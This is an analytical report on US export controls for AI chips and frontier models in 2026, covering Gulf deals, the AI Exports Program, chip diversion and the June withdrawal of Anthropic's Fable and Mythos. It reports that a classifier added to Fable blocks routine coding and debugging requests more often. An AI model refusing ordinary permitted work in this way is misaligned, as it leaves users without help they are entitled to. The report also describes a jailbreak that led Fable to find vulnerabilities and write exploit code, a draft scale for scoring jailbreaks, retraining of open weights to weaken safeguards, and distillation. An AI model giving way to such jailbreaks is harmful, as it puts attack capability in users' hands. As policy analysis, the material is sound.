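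Broad pledges are even harder to check. The UAE told the working group in March 2026 that it stood by its $1.4 trillion commitment and was already spending "at scale" on American digital infrastructure, but the State Department's release gives no amount for that spending. Carrington's *US approves Blackwells for G42, HUMAIN; US-Saudi summit news* describes the Saudi partnership as linking easier chip exports to new Saudi investment. The Commerce Department cited a May 2025 economic partnership with Qatar worth at least $1.2 trillion, while Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* reports no disclosed sums, sites or timetables for the new pact.

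The practical approach is to issue licences in instalments. The United States linked the first Emirati licences to investment plans, and it could tie each later batch of chips to investment already made.

### What ends the deal

Neither the UAE framework nor the Qatar announcement lists the breaches that would end it. In a March 2026 release, the United States called its commitments to the UAE "ironclad", including continued access to chips, "with demonstrable security compliance". The release does not state who judges compliance or whether the UAE would get time to fix a problem, so the condition could make the promise much weaker.

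American officials have several ways to back out of an agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse new licences or take a company off its approved list. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns countries that tolerate evasion and threatens temporary export bans on the foreign companies and people involved. Even a short interruption would be expensive for a partner that has spent billions on a campus.

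Close allies have little more protection. In September 2025, Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Washington suspended work on it that December during a trade dispute.

A fairer clause would distinguish between the reasons for ending supply. Proven diversion might justify an immediate stop, whereas a late investment or a missed audit could lead first to a warning and time to fix the problem. The agreement could also promise repairs and software updates for chips already delivered, unless the partner had diverted them. The exporter would lose some freedom, but the partner would have more reason to accept inspections and give up other suppliers.

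### Pax Silica

The United States launched the Pax Silica coalition in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and the minerals needed to make them. The UAE and Qatar joined in January 2026. On 15 November ten members, including the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full.

The signatories declare a "common understanding" that sensitive technology and critical infrastructure need protection. Sensitive technology includes goods or knowledge that would give hostile actors a military advantage or "undue economic leverage", and critical infrastructure includes ports, energy and communications networks. The signatories also support cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", so each country keeps its own. No member has to adopt a particular export control or refuse a particular sale, and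 none receives a right to buy chips.

This arrangement is much looser than CoCom, with no common list and no vetoes. Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, are also missing from the ten signatories.

The declaration could still lead to a firmer agreement. Its five proposed working groups would cover topics including supply-chain security and the use of AI in particular industries. The State Department had already started a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but questions how the government will finance and monitor them.

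### The American AI Exports Program

Under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, groups of companies called consortia first put together packages of technology. American officials then offer foreign buyers a menu of these packages. The Commerce Department now calls the program the American SI Exports Program because Trump ordered the government to rename AI "super intelligence", as The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains.

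Under the rules in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), a standing consortium must cover five layers:

1. Chips, servers, cloud services and other infrastructure.
2. Systems for preparing and labelling data.
3. AI models.
4. Security for the models and systems.
5. Applications, for example in healthcare or government.

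An American company must lead each consortium. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should come from manufacturing in the United States, though officials can approve a package that falls short. This threshold may be difficult to meet with chips made in Taiwan. Americans must normally own and control at least 51 per cent of the company behind the model. A foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware or models only in a package for its own country, and only if officials find that this serves American interests. The official term for such a company is "National Champion Enterprise", although the press has used "national champions" for the American companies.

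Companies from China and other "countries of concern" cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners. The rules also exclude Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The law firm Simpson Thacher calls the exclusion "near total" in *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), because a package may still contain some Chinese hardware if the consortium discloses it. The bar covers only what the consortium sells, so a buyer could still download a Chinese model and run it on the American chips.

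Companies submitted 78 applications before the first round closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department had aimed to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application, but it announced the first 33 designated consortia on 16 November, 139 days after the round closed. Only 19 companies lead these consortia, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

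Designated consortia get help from American diplomats, priority in licence reviews and referrals to public lenders. One possible source of finance is ExportAI, which the US Export-Import Bank launched in May, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Designation does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer. Priority will help less if most large exporters have it, since BIS has limited staff to review applications.

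Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The first designations do little to ease that concern. Salesforce, which leads one consortium, already supports government work in more than 30 countries, according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. A better test will be whether the packages win customers who would otherwise have chosen Chinese technology. A second route opened on 30 November for consortia pursuing a specific deal, which need to supply only the layers the customer wants.

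### The fear of losing access, and China's offer

Foreign buyers worry that the United States will cut them off once they depend on its technology. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a case from June 2026, when an American directive led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

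A partner's risk of being cut off depends on what it buys. A developer can quickly withdraw access to a model that runs on its own servers, but chips in the buyer's own building would keep working. Renting computing power from an American-run data centre in the partner's country carries an intermediate risk, because the chips stay in the country but the operator must obey American orders. Washington favours this arrangement in the Gulf. It protects the exporter against diversion better than letting the buyer house the chips, but leaves the partner more exposed to a cut-off.

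Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, keep the ability to run models at home, and use open-weight models as a backup. No government can switch off an open-weight model once a country has downloaded the weights. The strongest open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese companies.

The backup has been weaker than the best American models, at least for cyber security. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven.

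China's hardware offer is harder to assess. Huawei has expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*, and the export programme is partly a response. But Huawei cannot yet make enough AI chips for China, so it probably has few to spare for a campus the size of Abu Dhabi's. Running Chinese models still requires chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even at half a byte each, its weights would fill the memory of about ten H200s.

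## Restricting and releasing frontier models

A factory has to make every chip, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. So a single leak can defeat a control on weights.

Most customers never receive the weights. The developer keeps them on servers it controls, and customers send prompts over the internet, often through an API, which lets other software use the model. Lawyers dispute whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. According to WilmerHale, BIS later urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority to remote access. The House passed the bill in January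 2026, but it has not become law.

An export can also take place inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to that person's country. Permanent residents do not count as foreigners, but many researchers at AI companies do, so a control aimed at rivals abroad can stop some of a company's own staff from working on its models.

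### The 2025 control on model weights

The first American control on models, entry 4E091 in the AI Diffusion Rule, applied only to weights. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. BIS believed no existing model met these criteria, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The entry also applied to models trained abroad on controlled American chips.

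National Law Review reports that exporters would have needed a licence for every country, with a presumption of approval for the 18 top-tier allies and of denial for all other countries. Companies from those allies could have avoided the licence if they stored the weights in a facility that met American security standards. Their permanent employees would also have been exempt from the deemed-export rule, whatever their nationality.

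BIS exempted published weights, which anyone can download. It also exempted any closed model that had taken fewer operations to train than the most powerful published model. The control therefore applied only above

the larger of 10²⁶ operations and the training operations of the most powerful published model

If a company published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, every closed model trained with fewer operations would be exempt from the control. The exemption apparently did not depend on who had published the model, so a Chinese company could have raised the American threshold. The exemption followed the same logic as the foreign-availability test, but the number of training operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

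The exemption for published weights let an American developer publish its weights for the whole world without a licence, though the developer needed one to send them to a single bank in Brazil.

BIS added security rules, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), for facilities that stored controlled weights. Operators had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how much data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough to leak all the weights within six months, operators could provide access over it only through a narrow API they had checked for ways to extract the model.

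Suppose a closed model is as large as Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, with 1.4 terabytes of weights. A connection sending about 89 kilobytes a second could leak them in six months (1.4 trillion bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds). A chatbot answering a few hundred people at once sends roughly that much text, so limiting the connection's speed would not be enough to protect a popular model's weights.

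BIS's rules for approved data centres allowed ordinary customers to access models through an API, and BIS wrote that it would prohibit such access only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

BIS never enforced these restrictions. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the May 2025 announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. BIS deleted entry 4E091 in November 2026.

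The deletion probably changed little. The developers of the best closed models already had strong commercial reasons to guard their weights and served foreign customers over the internet. The Commerce Department had also shown in June that it could restrict a model without using 4E091.

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

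On 9 June the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for defending computer systems. American and British officials had reviewed Fable before its release, according to the think tank CEPA.

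On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

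On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either version.

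Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) apologised to customers and called the order a misunderstanding.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos. Around 100 American organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable remained unavailable, although it had stronger safeguards. One likely reason is that officials knew who would be using Mythos, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

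On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available again the next day. According to Gokkoyun (2026), Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Officials were now describing an approval, although the executive order had not required one four weeks earlier. Access to Mythos remained limited, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners at home and abroad.

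### The reasons given and the gaps in them

David Sacks, who had been the White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said that the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, presents this account alongside Anthropic's, in which a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor flaws.

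Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that all eight other models the company tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

Anthropic's argument is stronger, even though it ran the tests itself and chose whom to show the report. The government has published no evidence that the jailbreak gave users anything they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic also wrote that testers from the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

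Officials still had some reason to worry. Anthropic says Mythos finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards keep Fable's users from those abilities, so a small flaw in those safeguards might be an early sign of a larger one. That was a good reason to demand more tests and a quick repair, but a much weaker reason to take Mythos away from vetted defenders, since the reported jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards.

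The legal grounds fit the order poorly. Commerce cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It never explained why a risk from those countries justified a licence requirement for Canadians. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

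Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government also did not explain the exact threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, or whether other companies' models had the same weakness. An official told Axios that other models fell short of the level Mythos had set. But the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot rule out that the government was punishing a company it disliked.

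### What a control can be based on

The two American attempts suggest five possible bases for controlling models. Officials can combine these, as they did in June when they named two models and restricted access to them by nationality.

| Basis | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Entry 4E091 | The developer can calculate the number before release | Efficient training can produce a strong model below the threshold |
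| Named models | The 12 June letter | Officials can act within hours | Competitors' equivalent models escape |
| Users' nationality | The 12 June letter | It fits the deemed-export rule | Developers may have to cut off everyone |
| Tested capability | The "Mythos level" that officials mentioned | It targets the actual danger | Officials have published no test or threshold |
| Safeguards | Wide release of Fable, narrow release of Mythos | Ordinary users keep most of the model's abilities | Determined users can find ways around them |

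A list of approved organisations is easier to run than a nationality test, because a developer can verify a hundred customers but not the citizenship of everyone who opens an account. The exemption of 26 June used such a list. A list suits a specialised tool better than a public chatbot, since someone has to vet each organisation.

A capability threshold would apply equally to competitors. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, the agency could publish them under 0Y521, a temporary category of the Commerce Control List. Developers would then know before a release whether they needed a licence.

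Officials could also try to control particular answers, such as working attack code. Rozenshtein thinks an answer might legally count as technology if someone needs it to develop or use another controlled item. Harvard Law Review objects that the June letter covered whole models and named no such items. A control on answers would be narrower, but it would also depend on safeguards, because the developer would need a filter to recognise the forbidden answers.

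Any control based on safeguards needs a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four questions:

1. How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
2. How many kinds of attack does it work for?
3. How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
4. How easily can other people find it?

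Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria, since weaker models could do the same things and the method was narrow. It would score high on the third if, as Anthropic says, it amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's June proposal did not explain how to combine the scores. If they were added up, this jailbreak could look fairly serious, but it would not count at all under a rule that excluded jailbreaks with no gain in capability. Governments would need their own testers, because the companies drafting the scale also sell models and have an interest in low scores.

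Safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. To get the June controls lifted, it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. But the classifier also blocks Fable users' routine coding and debugging requests more often, and an older model answers them instead. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* predicts that this will make Fable harder to use for defending computer systems.

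### Promises in place of a licence

Lutnick lifted the licence requirement in return for commitments from Anthropic. According to his letter, quoted in The Indian Express (2026), the company agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised officials early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

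These promises go further than the original order because they also cover models that Anthropic has not yet built. But they are harder to enforce than licence conditions because Anthropic's published commitments include no penalties. The government's main leverage over the company is presumably the threat of another letter.

### Staged release and the choice of customers

OpenAI agreed to restrictions without receiving such a letter. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners, after telling officials who they were. It called this a short-term step and expected to release the model more broadly within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but objected to the government picking the customers.

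OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, but two weeks earlier the government had driven a competitor's best models off the market within a day. One person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now defy the White House.

A staged release can still be worthwhile if the organisations that protect power grids and banks get the model first, because they can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. The order of 12 June instead cut off the defenders who were already using Mythos. An open letter quoted by IAPP complained that the government had taken the best models away from defenders with no real risk to justify it.

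Altman's objection is strongest where the choice of customers affects competition. Early access lets a company build products or secure its systems before its competitors, so companies have a reason to lobby for it. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos were all American, so defenders in allied countries had to wait. Companies can also use security warnings against one another. Amazon's warning may have been sincere, but Amazon invests in Anthropic and competes in cloud services with some of Anthropic's other partners. The other companies that called officials have not been publicly named.

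Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that officials should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The company and its critics in government therefore disagree more about how officials should use this power than about whether they should have it. Published criteria, the same tests for every developer and a deadline for each decision would answer much of Altman's objection.

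*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks milder, proportionate remedies for security flaws in AI models. In June, for example, officials could have asked Anthropic to block one kind of request while both sides tested the jailbreak. The repair that ended the dispute blocked that kind of request.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, criticised the June episode as ad hoc policymaking. He pointed out that the bureau that had stopped Fable and Mythos was also allowing sales of advanced chips to China. The government had briefly denied Canadians an American model while licensing H200 chips for Tencent.

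### Open weights and distillation

A month after the order, the British AI Security Institute and CAISI published their tests of Kimi K3. Besides the simulated network attack, they tested it on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41.

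Open models were therefore far behind closed ones at the hardest attacks, and export controls could keep those abilities from some attackers for a time. Controls could do little to prevent easier attacks, because weaker models could already do what Fable had done for Amazon's researchers.

The tests also understate how useful open weights are to an attacker. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to weaken its safeguards further. An attacker might therefore prefer Kimi K3 to Fable, even though the model underlying Fable is stronger.

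Competition from open-weight models limits how long a restriction on a closed model is worth keeping. Suppose open-weight models catch up with a new closed model after eight months (an invented figure). A two-month staged release would give defenders a useful head start and delay foreign sales only briefly. A restriction still in force after a year would mostly send foreign customers to the open-weight model. To know when to lift the restriction, officials would have to test open models regularly, which is more work than the comparison of training operations that BIS planned under 4E091.

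Distillation could shorten that period. A company sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which lets it copy some of the original's abilities without obtaining the weights. Anthropic has warned repeatedly that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have done this to its models.

Controls on model weights and limits meant to prevent their theft do not stop distillation, because the copying company trains its model on a stronger model's ordinary answers and does not need the weights. A threshold based on training operations may also miss the copy, since distillation can take less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch.

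The Commerce Department could argue that distillation makes access to a model equivalent to receiving its technology. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing and compares models with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

Developers can make distillation harder by checking the identity of heavy users and looking for suspicious patterns of questions. A staged release helps because a hundred known organisations are easier to watch than millions of accounts. Once the public can use a model, a distiller can spread its questions across many accounts or go through a company in another country. If the distiller then publishes the weights of its own model, anyone the original developer refused to serve can use the copied abilities.

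## Keeping a relaxation from leaking, and reversing it

When a government lets one country buy AI chips, another country may end up using them. Someone may divert a lawfully exported chip to a buyer, place or use that the exporter's government has not authorised, or users in the other country may rent the chips' computing power remotely. An inspector can discover diversion by counting chips, but remote access doesn't move the chips, so it shows up only in the data centre's customer records.

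### How many chips have been diverted

Nobody has a reliable total for leaked chips. The published figures come from court cases, press investigations and trade records, and most are in dollars. Customs records cited by Crypto News Navigator allow a rough conversion from dollars to chips. They show that one cloud company, Megaspeed, imported 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each.

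In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). That would be about 4,700 chips. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips, or about 30,000, between April and July 2025. It also cites an indictment accusing Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 74,000, through an intermediary.

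These figures may overlap, so adding them could count some chips twice. Smuggled chips can cost more than $34,000, which would make the numbers smaller. But all three figures leave out chips that investigators and reporters did not find. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records and counted only chips that documents or trade data explicitly mentioned. It concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

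If prosecutors are right, the chips in the largest case equal only about 7 per cent of the computing power that China was expected to produce in 2026, counting each chip as one H100. But a few undetected cases of that size would add up to a substantial supply.

### The control on data centres

BIS addressed remote access in section 744.24 of the EAR, which took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the site gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or one of the other 21 countries in group D:5. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold in H200s is

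12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H200s to these customers without crossing the threshold. For Nvidia's newer B300, the limit is 222 chips, according to National Law Review. The total covers all such customers at a site, so three Chinese companies renting 300 H200s each would together exceed the threshold. It also covers linked sites that share work as one system, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a large installation between two buildings.

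BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions. But the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported.

Under the EAR, a supplier "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true. BIS expects suppliers to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

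The rule also covers customers elsewhere that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one, as Holland & Knight explains. This is probably the hardest part to apply, because a data centre can look up who owns its customer but may not know who the customer is training a model for.

**Changes of use.** A data centre may open with permitted customers and later take on Chinese ones. BIS treats that change as a new transfer of the chips, and whoever holds them needs a licence for it, even if they had no part in the original purchase. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

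**Recommender systems.** According to Holland & Knight, BIS waives the licence requirement for computing power that customers use solely to run a commercial recommender system, if the exporter files an online report. Such systems rank, filter or suggest products and content, for example in online shops and social media feeds. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The exception exempts a lot of ordinary business from licensing, but the same chips can train a language model, so someone has to keep checking what the customer runs.

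Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS did not define "significant" or say which prohibition the licence would lift.

### The industry's objections

Law firms that advise chip and data-centre companies have criticised the rule for several reasons, and BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

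WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for all of it, given the bureau's earlier advice that rental fell outside the EAR. BIS can reply that it is still regulating hardware, since a supplier needs the licence to ship chips. That is a good answer for new shipments, but a weaker one when a data centre takes on a Chinese customer without moving any chips, which counts as a transfer only because BIS has defined it as one.

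Companies also object that BIS is applying a new interpretation to past conduct. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded them in May that this includes Chinese companies' units abroad. In November BIS added that the phrase had always covered data centres where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power, and it told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned rental, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. The objection is strong because BIS's own earlier advice would have led a careful company to think rental was lawful.

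WilmerHale's complaint that the threshold is notably low is less convincing. The firm notes that it is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP a year that a customer could have bought without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule. But that allowance limited one buyer's annual purchases, while the new threshold applies only to computing power provided to companies from arms-embargoed countries and Macau.

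Finally, the checks are expensive. A chip supplier has to know who its customers' customers are, and Holland & Knight expects a significant burden throughout the supply chain. Some data centres may find it cheaper to turn away anyone with a Chinese connection, including customers the rule allows. BIS could reduce the cost by publishing a standard form for the checks and defining more precisely when data centres count as linked.

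### Safeguards and their limits

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer screening | Blacklisted buyers, Chinese parent companies, implausible orders | Well-disguised front companies; later changes of owner or use | Suppliers' time and delays for honest buyers |
| Named approvals | Shipments to anyone not on the list | Misuse by an approved buyer | Officials' time; newcomers have to wait |
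| Reporting | Orders out of proportion to a buyer's business | False or incomplete reports | Analysts to read and compare the reports |
| Inspection | Missing chips | Remote use; chips moved after the visit | Trained staff and the host government's consent |
| Location checks | Chips that have left the approved area | Who is using a chip and for what | Engineering work and buyers' distrust |

Screening depends on sellers, who lose money whenever they refuse an order. In June 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the accuracy of Nvidia's public statements about diversion, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026).

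Reports are more useful when an inspector can compare them with the chips on site. Suppliers must report monthly on shipments to American companies in Singapore and the other four newly restricted countries, giving the recipient, its ultimate parent, the product, the quantity and the TPP (National Law Review, 2026). They do not have to report where the chips are a year later. The AI Diffusion Rule's trusted data-centre programme came closer to requiring this, because some operators had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries (CustomsMobile). BIS abolished the programme in November 2026.

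Location checks could fill this gap. investingLive (2025) reported that calls for chip tracking grew in Washington after prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with exporting 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Malaysia. One possible check times how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds, including the signal's trip both ways, is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that chip cannot be in China. A slow response is much weaker evidence of location, because network congestion also causes delays. The chip would also need a secret key so that another device could not respond in its place.

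These safeguards deter cheating only if the penalties are high enough. In February 2026 BIS fined the equipment maker Applied Materials about $252 million for shipping $126 million of machinery to a blacklisted Chinese company through South Korea. The legal maximum is twice the value of the goods, which is what Applied Materials was fined. In June BIS fined Bosch, which had reported its own violations, half the value of its illegal shipments to Huawei. If a seller's profit on illegal sales were half the price (an invented figure), even the maximum fine would wipe out the expected profit only if the chance of getting caught were at least one in four. Prison sentences and lost business add to the deterrent, but they also depend on detection.

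### Warning signs at Megaspeed

American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, helped divert Nvidia chips to China. Thairath Online reports that the company has denied all the allegations. No criminal charges had been reported when the United States blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026.

Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) found in Megaspeed's business filings that its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from zero to $294 million. Yet its 2024 cash-flow statement showed only $844,555 going into investments. Supplier credit or direct payments by customers might explain the difference, but a seller should have asked who was paying for the chips.

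Megaspeed's ownership was also hard to follow. It belongs to Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023, and both companies list the same two people as their only officers. C4ADS describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Many legitimate businesses use holding companies, so this structure would mean little without the other signs.

The most specific warning sign was a mismatch between imports and installed chips. More than half of the imported hardware was from Nvidia's Blackwell line, according to Crypto News Navigator, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited data centres. Investigators can also compare the number of chips with the available electricity. Megaspeed had 68.4 megawatts at a Malaysian site until the landlord ended its contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced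 tenant*. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, that would power roughly 34,000 of the 136,000 chips. The rest could have been at other sites or in storage, so an investigator would need a full list of locations before concluding that any were missing.

The authorities responded slowly. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) summarises an official timeline in which the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected a site with Singaporean police. Crypto News Navigator reports that another batch of Blackwell chips still arrived in late 2025. If so, Nvidia's refusal to sell did not stop the supply, perhaps because other companies also sell servers containing its chips.

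Megaspeed was one of the seven South-East Asian companies that BIS added to the Entity List that November, citing a "significant risk" of diversion without finding that any had occurred. Another, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which says that Apex never diverted restricted chips. Chris McGuire argued that the listing would have almost no effect because BIS left out a designation that would have extended the restrictions to more foreign-made goods. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, however, a separate rule already covers advanced chips made in Taiwan, so the omission mainly affects weaker ones.

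The investigation also depends on other governments. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it is investigating Megaspeed under its own laws. Malaysia has required permits for re-exporting advanced American AI chips since July 2025 and never gave one to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Malaysia's trade ministry is now checking whether any chips left the country, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*.

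### Reversing a relaxation

An exporting country can stop sales within a day, but it cannot recall chips already sold. They belong to the buyer, are in a country where the exporter's officials have no power to seize them, and work without the seller's help. A Chinese institute did return a Sun computer in 1997, but that was one machine, and China lost little by returning it.

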